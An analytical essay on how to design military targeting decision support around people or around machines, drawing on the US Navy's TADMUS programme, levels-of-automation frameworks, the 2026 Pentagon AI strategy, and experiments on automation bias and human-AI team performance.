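The fullest historical case of the whole method began after the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an attacking aircraft. The Navy's inquiry found that the ship's Aegis radar and weapons system had shown the airliner climbing, although people in the combat information centre had reported it descending. A congressional investigation suggested that stress may have played a part, and the Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS).

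*Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) names a second event behind the programme. In 1987 the captain of another US ship, the Stark, judged an approaching aircraft harmless and held his fire, and some of his crew died in the attack. The two errors are opposites, so the Navy could not solve the problem by making captains quicker or slower to shoot.

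The researchers focused on two people, the commanding officer and the tactical action officer, who together decide whether a contact is a threat and how to respond. Hutchins and colleagues write that, with full data, these officers would use about twelve variables, few of which are decisive on their own. Officers generally don't regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as a threat and worry more about one below 10,000, but many aircraft fly between those altitudes. A low aircraft may slow down to improve its aim or for some innocent reason.

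*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports the results of an earlier cognitive task analysis of how the two officers reason. In 87% of the exchanges of information about what was happening, the officers matched features of the situation with things they had seen before. In 12%, they built a story to explain evidence that didn't fit. When choosing what to do, they recognised a suitable tactic from the rules of engagement 94% of the time and worked out a strategy from more general experience 6% of the time.

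These figures are a problem for the proposal to divide a choice into components. DeWees and colleagues describe a rational choice among listed alternatives, but they acknowledge that pilots don't calculate like that in the cockpit. The Navy's officers rarely compared alternatives. Entering points for each outcome would be quite different from what makes a commander good at her job, and her points might not match the decisions she makes at sea.

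Hutchins and Kowalski (1993), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, put ten teams through simulated incidents in the Persian Gulf to find out where people fell short. They counted 148 errors. The most common was losing the tactical picture, with 33, and in 21 cases a team failed to act on a message from one of its own members. Teams were also sometimes slow to detect important contacts or failed to respond as the rules of engagement required. Morrison and colleagues add that people under load confused track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, and misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Some also kept their first judgement of a contact regardless of later information.

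The parts of the display answer these findings closely, as Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, explain:

| What the researchers had found | Part of the display | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Officers recognise patterns, but have to remember earlier readings | Track history | The contact's past height and distance as a graph, with the reach of both sides' weapons |
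| They confuse or forget readings | Track summary | Labelled current values, and in a later version an arrow for rising or falling height |
| They leave out required actions | Response manager | Bars for the earliest and latest useful moment for each action |
| They hold on to a first judgement | Basis for assessment | Evidence for and against, and the assumptions behind each conclusion |
| They compare a contact with known types | Comparison to normal values | Coloured squares for readings that fit or don't fit a threat |
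| They fix on one contact and miss others | Priority list and alerts | All important contacts in order, with the next action for each |

Hutchins and colleagues distinguish a command display, which gives an instruction without reasons, from a status display, which shows what is known and leaves the conclusion to the user. They preferred status displays because an officer who receives only the instruction "engage" has to work backwards to judge whether it is justified. The response manager combines the two by prompting an action and showing that the aircraft has come into range for it.

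Officers' views also changed the plan. In 1993 Hutchins and Kowalski expected the display to filter out harmless background traffic. By 1996 Morrison and colleagues had decided that it should not filter or heavily process the data. Hutchins and colleagues report that officers who tried early versions wanted to see the raw data before they decided to engage. The display still contained machine judgements, because it ranked the contacts and labelled each one as a threat or not. Officers later asked for a way to override both the rankings and the labels.

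### The test on eight crews

Morrison and colleagues tested a prototype with eight expert Navy teams in a simulated combat information centre. Each team played four peacekeeping scenarios, two with its usual displays and two with the new display added, for a total of 32 runs. The scenarios presented many contacts in a short time, and a good number were ambiguous. The experimenters varied the order so that practice would not favour either condition. At set moments, they asked each team which contacts mattered most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts.

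With the new display, the teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario. The difference disappeared late in the scenario, perhaps because the dangerous contacts had become obvious by then. Teams were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats, and they exchanged fewer messages about basic sensor data. Observers who checked once a minute found the officers attending to the new display 66% of the time. The officers rated its usefulness at 5.97 out of 7.

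These results are encouraging for a first prototype, but only eight teams took part, and they were tested in a simulator rather than on a ship under attack. Morrison and colleagues could not measure how much each part of the display contributed. They had also predicted that teams with a better picture of the situation would hold back from provocative acts, such as warning an aircraft or pointing a fire-control radar at it, but they found no difference. Some of their experts replied that such acts may be a poor measure in crowded coastal waters. This explanation is reasonable, but they gave it after the result was known.

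A more serious gap is that the only evidence that the display would prevent another Vincennes, the kind of mistake that started the programme, is the officers' own high ratings of the basis for assessment. The performance measures that improved were noticing threats and defending against them, which have more to do with the Stark.

The test compared the old displays alone with the old displays plus a new one. The result supports this particular display and shows that the method can produce something useful. It can't show that starting from the human task works better than starting from the machine, because engineers who started from the radar data and never interviewed a captain might also have built an extra screen that helped.

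Other researchers continued the work. In *A Benchmark Usability Study of the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, Schmorrow examined how usable the display was and recommended fixes. In *Air Threat Assessment*, Liebhaber and Feher used later studies of naval officers to develop display guidelines and a model of how the officers judge threats. In the 1999 paper *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith planned a final experiment comparing eight six-person teams on ordinary displays with eight that had both the new display and special training. This comparison could measure the combined effect of the display and training, but not the effect of each.

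### Slow, backward-looking and soon out of date

Task analysis can be much shorter than the TADMUS programme, which critics can cite as evidence that it is slow. TADMUS ran for about nine years, while Vreeland's whole deployment lasted ten months, but much of the nine years went on other things, including a large body of research on training. Measurement was also difficult. Johnston and colleagues say that getting raters to agree on how well a team had performed was a major challenge. Hutchins and Kowalski had met a similar problem, because in their scenarios the suspicious aircraft flew away at the end. Turning the ship to see whether an aircraft adjusted its course would have been a good test of its intentions, but only one team did it, and Hutchins and Kowalski didn't think they could mark the others down for not doing so. Anyone who wants to know whether a targeting system improves judgement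 will face this difficulty, wherever the design started. A few interviews about cases like the adobe house would already have told a design team a lot, but would have missed rare errors that show up when ten teams are tested in a simulator.

The objection that task analysis records present habits is stronger. The TADMUS researchers set out to match the strategies that experts already used, and the response manager put existing battle orders on a screen. If experts recognise the wrong pattern, a display that helps them recognise patterns faster could make things worse. The researchers saw this risk and designed the basis for assessment to counter the habit of sticking with a first judgement. But the analysis still misled them about what officers would want, which they discovered only by testing with real crews. The comparison to normal values supported feature matching, by far the most common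 way of reasoning, yet officers didn't like the comparison or use it as intended, and Morrison and colleagues dropped it from the next version.

Cognitive work analysis partly answers this by describing purposes and limits that apply under any procedure. Anyone searching the depot, by whatever method, has to tell bunkers in use from empty ones, with limited flying hours and without harming people uninvolved in the war. A team that writes down these purposes and limits can consider ways of searching that no Marine has tried.

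Designing from the human decision task is hardest when the work doesn't exist yet, which human-factors researchers call the envisioned-world problem. Nobody could have interviewed Vreeland about supervising ten autonomous drones, because he had never done it. He expected that the right relationship between people and machines would probably not become clear until the military was using AI. That favours building a system first and studying it afterwards, which is close to the machine-centred order.

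Van Diggelen and colleagues used an approach between the two. They wrote a scenario about a search for victims and suspects after an explosion in a block of flats, and added variations, such as one in which the radio link failed. Eight soldiers then worked through it in virtual reality, walking on a treadmill alongside a simulated robot dog. Some wanted control but didn't want to approve every action, and they felt they lost control when the robot was out of sight. The researchers turned both complaints into requirements for the next version. A week later the soldiers returned for a workshop on values, where they pointed out that enemies who spotted the robot would know troops were coming.

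The project started only partly from a human task, since the Dutch defence ministry had already said that it wanted to use robots, and the researchers chose the robot dog before they wrote the scenario. But the soldiers still had a chance to change the design while changes were easy to make. They noticed, for instance, that the robot's cameras would be about 70 centimetres off the ground, so it could miss a victim whom a standing soldier would see. A study of how soldiers search buildings without robots probably wouldn't have revealed this problem.

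## How does a design that starts from the machine loop work?

The Dutch team chose its robot dog before it wrote the scenario. Machine-centred design goes further in starting from the technology. For the barn, it might start from a trained model that picks out rocket launchers in drone video.

The model is of little use to a brigade by itself, so engineers connect it to the rest of the data path, from tracking to the match with an aircraft. The result is a pipeline, a chain of programs in which each takes the previous one's output as its input. Somebody then draws the pipeline as an OODA loop to explain it to a military customer. The camera and the model make up the "observe" step, the comparison with radar is "orient", the ranking and matching are "decide", and the aircraft carries out "act".

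So far nothing in the chain requires a person. The team then adds people where it has to. The law may require somebody to judge whether a strike would do excessive harm to civilians, and policy may require a senior officer's approval. People are also needed where the machine is weak. If the model mistakes hay trailers for launch rails, an analyst has to confirm its marks.

That account is simplified, but Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, writes that much the same attitude predominates among engineers. They automate as much as possible, and some accept people only because a regulator insists or because something rare might go wrong. She writes that many control engineers regard the person as a disturbance they should design out. She had taught engineers for more than a decade, but she offers no survey to support this judgement. Official descriptions can have the same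 emphasis. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office describes the Maven Smart System by what it does with sensor data and doesn't mention anyone's decision, though a one-line description can't show how a team designed the system.

### What reaches the operator

By the time the team designs the operator's screen, its earlier choices have determined most of what will appear there. The operator sees the kinds of object the model can label. To save bandwidth, the software may send only a small piece of the picture around each mark, and a piece thirty metres across leaves out a farmhouse forty metres from the barn. The list puts the highest score first, although the commander might care more about the launcher closest to the town. The label and score arrive with the picture, so the operator reads the machine's answer before forming her own.

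The pipeline also limits how long she can look. Suppose that it nominates $r$ sites an hour, and that $m$ operators spend a share $f$ of their time on nominations. Unless a queue builds up, the average time for each site, in seconds, is at most

$$t = \frac{3600\,m f}{r}$$

If two operators each spend three-quarters of their time checking sites, and sixty sites come in every hour, they have 90 seconds for each site. If a programmer lowers the detector's cut-off to catch more launchers and the number of sites doubles, the operators have only 45 seconds for each. Nobody has decided that 45 seconds is enough to look for a farmhouse, and the operators may never learn why their work has become harder.

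Whether that is enough time depends on the operator's role. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a person in a loop can have, and recommend that policymakers state which one they want. An operator in a corrective role needs time to catch mistakes, and usually some information from outside the pipeline. One in a friction role slows the machine down on purpose. In a stand-in role, her presence only shows that somebody has done something about the risks, whether or not she has any effect. An operator with a button at the end of a fast pipeline can easily fill the stand-in role, but is poorly placed to correct mistakes. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 raised a similar worry, that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that rely on AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

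### A machine with its own OODA loop

Blaha's *Interactive OODA Processes for Operational Joint Human-Machine Intelligence* gives the machine a full OODA loop, laid out like Boyd's own sketch, whereas matching a pipeline to Boyd's four words is usually a matter of presentation. The machine observes its own activity as well as input from sensors and data streams. In the orientation box, chip architecture replaces genetic heritage, the operating system replaces cultural traditions, and "machine intelligence", meaning what algorithms have learned and databases hold, replaces previous experience. New information and analyses/synthesis keep their names. The machine may make several decisions in parallel on one pass through the loop.

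Blaha defines this loop independently of any person and then asks how to connect it to a human one, so her order is machine-centred even though her aim is a better team. She describes two kinds of connection. In concurrent loops, the person and the machine each observe the world for themselves and treat messages from the other as one more source of information. In integrated loops, one's actions are what the other observes. People who manage satellites or defend computer networks often work in integrated loops, since they see their surroundings only through the machine.

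The operator in front of the barn is in that position too. Blaha notes that a machine's actions mostly affect what happens between the incoming data and the user's display, so the operator's "observe" begins at the machine's "act". Blaha wants the display to show what the machine decided as well as what it did. Her two diagrams also suggest giving the operator a source that the pipeline doesn't control, such as radio contact with a patrol near the farm, which might help the operator more than any explanation on the screen.

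Blaha would add models of the human user to the machine's orientation, an idea that no human staff process would suggest. A fighter aircraft could then predict from physiological data that its pilot was about to pass out for lack of oxygen. She also applies the idea of being out of the loop to machines. People make mistakes because they misunderstand what the machine is doing, but a machine can also miss a person's input, or reason correctly from a wrong model of its user. If it keeps running while one shift replaces another, it will have no information about changes that only people have noticed.

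Blaha presents this as a language for comparing designs. She doesn't claim to show how to build one, and she reports no test. Parts of the analogy are weak. Two detectors with identical chips and operating systems can give different results for the barn because engineers trained them on different pictures, so nearly everything that matters for orientation falls under "machine intelligence". An officer may know from her upbringing what farmers keep in barns, but an operating system provides no comparable knowledge.

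### Lists, levels and stages

Once a team has a pipeline and some people, it has to divide the work between them, which engineers call function allocation. The oldest tool for this comes from air traffic control. In 1951 ten psychologists drew up a research plan for American controllers, and Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, listed what people and machines each do better:

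| People | Machines |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light and sound | Responding quickly and with great force |
| Recognising a thing under changed conditions, such as one's own car covered in dust | Repeating routine work without boredom |
| Improvising | Computing, and working through all the deductions from a set of rules |
| Recalling the right experience years later, and using judgement | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
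| Reasoning from many facts to a new principle | Doing several things at once |

Fitts and colleagues warned that they could not foresee what machines engineers would build, and that some of their statements were little better than informed opinion. The row on recognition is now clearly dated, because a detector that finds launchers in different light and from different angles does a version of what they assigned to people.

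Their advice is less well known. They considered four possible roles for people, ranging from none at all to doing most of the critical work with better displays. They thought one of these, having people monitor equipment as it ran, would often work badly, since experiments had shown that people become inattentive and sometimes fall asleep when little happens. A monitor who takes over in an emergency also needs to know what was going on just before it. They concluded that human work should be active and interesting, and that as a rule "machines should monitor men". Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee behind the report, warned in his foreword that not everyone would accept this. In the barn example, following their rule would mean that the staff chose the strike and software stopped them if a house lay within the weapon's danger area. The pipeline with an approval button instead has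 people check the software's choice.

A second tool describes how much of a task the machine has. It goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. The ten levels of automation, in the later version that Cummings prints, are roughly these:

1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
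3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

A difference of one level can matter a great deal. If the operator leaves her screen for a minute, the system will not strike the barn at level 5, but it will at level 6.

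A single level for a whole system hides differences between its parts. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into four stages, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. In the barn system, software acquires and analyses almost everything by itself, then suggests a match and waits for approval. Calling the whole system "level 5" would be accurate for the decision, but rating each stage separately also shows that the operator is approving a conclusion from evidence she had no part in gathering. The stages resemble observe, orient, decide and act, so a team can easily fill in a level for each step of an existing pipeline without asking what the commander has to decide.

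A setting in the middle of the scale, where people and the system share the work, can make performance worse. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, an older laboratory experiment, found that performance was significantly worse when people and the system generated options jointly than when either did so alone. Automating the choice between options lowered the operators' workload and raised their awareness of the situation, but improved performance only slightly. The experiment used a single control task, so designers can't use it to decide where to set the levels for targeting.

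### What the lists leave to people

A team that automates every task Fitts's table assigns to machines leaves people with whatever remains, which may not make a sensible job. The barn's operator might have to confirm marks when the score is doubtful, deal with jammed radio links and answer for the strike. These tasks have little to do with one another, and none of them helps her follow the situation.

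Sidney Dekker and David Woods made a deeper criticism in 2002, arguing that allocation by lists assumes a designer can replace a person with a machine at one point and leave everything around it unchanged. But the replacement changes the work. Staff who hand video over to a detector take on new tasks, such as choosing the cut-off, noticing when the model has begun to fail on snow-covered ground, and explaining to headquarters why the software nominated a barn. Cummings reports this objection to "points of substitution" and adds that they attract engineers, who are trained to reduce variability.

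Crootof and colleagues find the same mistake among policymakers, who respond to a machine's shortcomings by inserting a person. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after the phrase "men are better at, machines are better at". The combination can have the weaknesses of both, and new ones at the handover, as when a car hands control to its driver moments before a crash. This objection also applies to a human-centred team if it only fills in a table of who does what. Vreeland's depot produced such a table, and also needed to check what he would no longer learn.

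The critics are more convincing about how designers use these tools than about the original works. Fitts and colleagues had warned against passive monitoring, and Parasuraman and colleagues wrote that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it. Cummings similarly defends the levels, writing that nobody meant them as rigid design rules and that they gave engineers a way to talk about competing designs.

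In its 2012 report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, a task force of the Defense Science Board, a group of outside experts who advise the Pentagon, recommended giving up levels of autonomy as a guide to design. It thought the levels drew attention to the computer rather than its collaboration with the operator, and wrongly implied that a system would stay at one level for a whole mission. It proposed that designers allocate particular mental tasks between people and computers, vary the allocation with the phase of the mission and the rank of the person, and make the trade-offs explicit. Much of this is close to starting from the decision task, but the task force did not require designers to analyse that task before they had a machine.

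Cummings proposes a different test, based on the kind of behaviour and how uncertain the situation is. Machines suit well-practised skills, such as keeping an aircraft steady, if their sensors are reliable. They can also follow rules, but somebody has to notice when the rules don't fit. People are strongest in new and uncertain situations. After an airliner lost its engines over New York in 2009, the captain decided to land on the Hudson River, while the flight computers worked out the best gliding speed and kept the aircraft trimmed. In the barn example, her test would probably have the machine fly the drone and a person decide whether to strike near a house. The detector's role would depend on how well its sensors cope with dust, darkness and camouflage.

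### The case for beginning with the machine

Despite these problems, there are good reasons to start from the machine, which can do things that nobody would think to ask for. At the Iraqi depot, a suitable program with enough drone coverage could have compared the movements of every vehicle over several months and picked out bunkers whose traffic rose on the same nights. Vreeland would hardly have mentioned such a comparison in an interview about his work, because no analyst could have made it.

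Starting from the machine also makes it easier to drop old procedures. A team that took Vreeland's daily routine too literally might have built him a quicker way to paste pictures into PowerPoint. A careful task analyst would avoid that by asking what the slides were for, but an engineer who starts with the video has no slides to preserve.

The Pentagon turned this argument into policy on 9 January 2026, when Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War, as the US Defense Department now calls itself. The Department of War (2026) wants to become "AI-first", which it says takes more than adding AI to existing workflows. Its staff are to rebuild workflows and tactics as people would have designed them "if current AI technology existed when they were created". One of the strategy's seven leading projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for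 battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to carrying out strikes.

That instruction is less machine-centred than it may sound. A workflow has a purpose, so a team could follow the strategy by first writing down the commander's decision and then asking how software available today would support it. But the incentives favour starting with the machine. Under the strategy, officials must measure how fast they deploy AI and how many people adopt it. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI are subject to a resource review, and a monthly board can waive requirements that are not in statute. The strategy has no measure of whether commanders make better decisions, though "mission impact" could be defined to include one.

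Speed is the third advantage, and the strategy relies on it most. Users of each leading project were to demonstrate it for the first time within six months, and suppliers are to provide the newest models within 30 days of public release. For a ten-month deployment like Vreeland's, a tool that arrives in three months is far more useful than a better one that arrives after the deployment ends.

The strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This may be right for software that sorts spare parts. It is much harder to accept as a general rule, because in a case like the barn, next month's update can't undo a mistaken strike. Each update can also change what a score of 0.91 means, so somebody has to check the cut-off again, and what operators have learned about the old model's mistakes may no longer help them. The strategy is an order to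 a department, and it includes no comparison to show whether its approach produces better decisions.

### When users reshape the machine

A quickly built prototype rarely stays as its engineers made it. Under the same strategy, developers are to put AI in operators' hands and gather their feedback "within days not years", and another of its projects, Swarm Forge, pairs combat units with technologists to try out new ways of fighting. After a few rounds of feedback, the operators in the barn example might have a wider picture that includes the farmhouse, a list sorted by distance from the town, and a button that asks for a second drone. A human-centred team could have arrived at the same screen by starting from the operators' decisions. That approach also depends on feedback, as the TADMUS researchers needed real crews to tell them which part of the display to drop.

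Users can also shape the machine's behaviour before a mission. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) describes how officers and senior enlisted sailors on ships with the Aegis combat system review the coming mission and prepare packages of automatic behaviour, which the captain can later activate. Although engineers built the machine loop, the crew decides in advance much of what it may do. Feldman and colleagues want users of AI weapons to keep this kind of control, so that they can adjust a system's behaviour and confirm that the change has worked.

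They also predict movement in the other direction. If an AI system works well, its users will want more help from it, and each success will move people further out of the loop, first to supervising and finally to being a "killswitch operator". They think a treaty could prevent this. If their prediction is right, a system that started from the commander's task could end up leaving a person with only a killswitch, just like one that started from a detector.

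The starting point matters less for parts of a system that are easy to change later. A team can widen a picture or re-sort a list in a week. It is much harder to move the human decision from the end of the pipeline to the beginning, so that the commander chooses the area and the kinds of target before the software nominates anything, because every program after that point would need different inputs. Operators may not think to ask for this change because they comment on the screen in front of them. The commander, who never uses that screen, may not be among the people the developers ask.

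## Do people decide better before or after the machine's answer?

The operator in the barn example reads the detector's label and score before she studies the picture. The developers could reverse that order in a week by hiding the score until she has recorded her own judgement. Experiments can help show whether the change would be worth making, though many address the broader question of whether a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone.

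### What a person adds, and to what

The widest survey of such experiments comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 separate results. The participants included doctors, students and crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. Each experiment had measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. To put scores from different tasks on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' $g$:

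$$g = J\,\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{together}} - \bar{x}_{\text{baseline}}}{s}$$

The top of the fraction is the difference between two average scores, $s$ is the standard deviation (how much individual scores vary), and $J$ is a small correction for experiments with few participants. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a $g$ of 0.5 means the averages differ by about five points.

People working with AI did better than people working alone ($g$ = +0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than either the person or the AI, whichever was better alone ($g$ = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). Both results appear in an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, where the AI's advice raised people's accuracy from 55% to 69%, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time.

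The same experimenters used the same procedure for identifying birds in pictures. The AI again scored 73%, but people alone scored 81% and the combination reached 90%. Across the whole collection, Vaccaro and colleagues found that the combination beat both when people were better than the AI ($g$ = +0.46), but fell short of the AI when the AI was better ($g$ = −0.54). They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the machine. If they are right, a reviewer who improves the results of a mediocre detector may worsen the results of a better one that replaces it.

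The right comparison for a military depends on what it may hand over to software. If a commander has to decide on the strike herself, the AI alone is not an option, so the relevant comparison is with people alone, and it favours giving her the software. For a step that software could do by itself, such as linking marks from frame to frame, the relevant comparison is with whichever does better alone, the person or the AI, and adding a person needs a justification.

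The losses came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options ($g$ = −0.27), as an operator does when she approves or rejects a target. In most of these experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and then the person made the final choice. Vaccaro and colleagues think the results might have improved if the AI had been given only the parts it was clearly better at. Only three experiments had divided the work this way in advance. Their average effect was positive (+0.22), but the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so they don't establish whether dividing the work helps.

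In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated their 2024 findings for newer systems by combining 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = +0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few experimenters had tested the AI by itself. This time, dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results on both comparisons. The researchers call this finding exploratory, since experiments with divided work may differ from the rest in other ways. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The update is therefore a useful check on the 2024 findings but doesn't replace them, especially for a launcher detector,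 which is not generative AI.

### Two kinds of error

A score for accuracy usually counts every mistake the same. Somebody who reviews target nominations can make two very different mistakes, passing a wrong recommendation or rejecting a right one. Suppose, with invented figures, that software makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong:

| Review | Wrong ones passed | Right ones rejected | All errors |
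|---|---|---|---|
| None, every recommendation passes | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Reviewer judges independently | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| Reviewer sees the answer first | 75 | 18 | 93 |

The reviewer who sees the machine's answer first makes the fewest errors. The independent reviewer makes more errors than the software would have made without review, so an experimenter who measured accuracy would report that this reviewer had made the system worse. But the independent reviewer stops 70 of the 100 wrong recommendations, while the other stops 25.

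Let passing a wrong recommendation cost $k$ times as much as rejecting a right one. Independent review is better if

$$30k + 90 < 75k + 18, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad k > \frac{72}{45} = 1.6$$

For the commander who considered a mistaken strike four times as bad as a correct one was good, $k = 4$, which is well above that threshold. At that value, the total loss is 210 units with independent review and 318 units when the reviewer sees the machine's answer first.

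The threshold rises as the software improves. Suppose only 10 recommendations in 1,000 are wrong, and each reviewer misses wrong ones and rejects right ones at the same rates as before. On average, the independent reviewer then passes 3 wrong recommendations and rejects 99 right ones, while the other reviewer passes 7.5 wrong ones and rejects 19.8 right ones. Independent review is now better only if $k$ is above 17.6. At a ratio of four it does more harm than good, but it is still worthwhile for the commander who thinks farm workers may be asleep in the barn and puts the ratio at nineteen.

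A second analyst could also re-examine the rejected recommendations. In the original example, the independent reviewer rejects 160, of which 90 are right and 70 wrong. If the second analyst restores 80 of the right ones and mistakenly clears 5 of the wrong ones, the procedure ends with 45 errors. The reviewer who sees the machine's answer first sends him only 43 cases, and he never sees the 75 wrong recommendations she approved. Independent judgement can therefore produce better decisions, but at three minutes a case the second analyst needs eight hours for the independent reviewer's rejections and a little over two for the other reviewer's.

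### Judging first

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested people who had to judge before they received advice. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They had to identify it by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with partly hidden aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds for each.

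In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right. In the remaining rounds, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a case of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

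The effect is small, and a participant who corrected an error because the AI was right also counted as switching. The curve therefore shows how readily people gave way to the AI, but it is weaker evidence of how often the AI misled them.

A later experiment suggests that military participants may differ from the public, although Horowitz and Kahn had seen no reason why personnel who identify aircraft for a living should. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%. These estimates are adjusted for age, sex,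 practice scores and views of AI. The paper's headline figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are lower because they are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.

Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of rounds. This result is doubtful because they count anyone who did not switch answers as having rejected the advice. Their totals, 516 rounds for cadets and 1,592 for civilians, almost exactly match the number of easier rounds in which an AI gave any advice, so they seem to include rounds where the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. A cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept her answer would then count as rejecting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may have kept their answers for reasons other than distrust.

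The cadets switched nearly twice as often when they were told that the adviser had been extensively tested, which is how a commander would want them to behave. The description made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' response may come from their training, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task from the start, getting 77% right in practice against the civilians' 52%, and they took the test three years later, when many more people had used AI.

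### With the answer a click away

In the three experiments in Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), 1,372 participants answered seven questions, each designed to have a tempting wrong answer. A question of this type might ask how much a battery costs if a radio and the battery cost $110 together and the radio costs $100 more than the battery. Most people first think of $10, but the answer is $5. Participants could consult a chatbot on the same screen whenever they liked. The experimenters had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong one to others, each with a short explanation.

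In the first experiment, 121 people worked without AI and answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. The other 238 could use the chatbot, and opened it for just over half of the questions. They got 71.0% right when it was set to be accurate and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer 79.8% of the time. They were also about 12 points out of 100 more confident in their answers than the people without AI, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

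The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, and it is smaller than the gain from right answers. An assistant that was right more than about 36% of the time would have raised the average score, based on these figures and assuming people used it in the same way. A commander would not treat every wrong answer as equally bad, as this calculation does.

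The second experiment, with 485 people, gave about half of them a limit of 30 seconds per question. People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 74.6% of the time without the limit and 72.3% with it. The limit had a larger effect on accuracy when people worked without AI, which fell from 46.9% to 32.6%, with unanswered questions counted as wrong.

*There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026), an opinion piece in Stanford's student newspaper, gives a more alarming version. It says that under the time limit the odds of giving in to a wrong AI, instead of correcting it, were about three times as high, and applies this to war. Shaw and Nave do report an odds ratio of 3.19 across their three experiments combined, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.03 to 9.88, and it compares following the wrong answer with rejecting it and finding the right one.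 In the pooled data, the limit cut successful corrections by about 12 percentage points, to 6.2%, and increased the share of people who rejected the AI but still got the question wrong by about 8 points, to 13.8%. The share who followed the AI therefore rose by only about four points. Time pressure mainly made people worse at correcting the machine, which is still a serious problem for an operator who has 45 seconds per site.

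In the third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned at once whether they were right. Among those who consulted the chatbot, the share of its wrong answers they rejected rose from 20.0% to 42.3%. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, 92.2% of the time against 87.6%. Making people more suspicious of the chatbot would not, by itself, have reduced both kinds of error. Shaw and Nave changed payment and feedback together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

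### Making people commit before they see the advice

The aircraft and Wharton experiments do not offer a fair test of whether judging first helps. Civilians in the aircraft experiments switched to wrong AI advice in about 18% of cases, and Wharton participants followed it in about three-quarters, but the two figures were counted differently. The aircraft figure includes only changed answers, so it leaves out people who were wrong from the start and stayed wrong. The Wharton figure includes anyone who gave the chatbot's wrong answer after consulting it, even if they would have made the same mistake alone. The tasks also differed, and the Wharton participants chose when to ask. They could have worked out an answer before opening the chatbot, so they did not always see the machine's answer first.

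None of these experiments tested the order itself. A test would need to randomly assign similar people to make their own judgement either before or after seeing the machine's answer, with the same pictures, machine answers and time for both groups. It would also need to count separately how often people accepted wrong recommendations and how often they rejected right ones, because a single accuracy score could favour either order depending on how often the machine was wrong.

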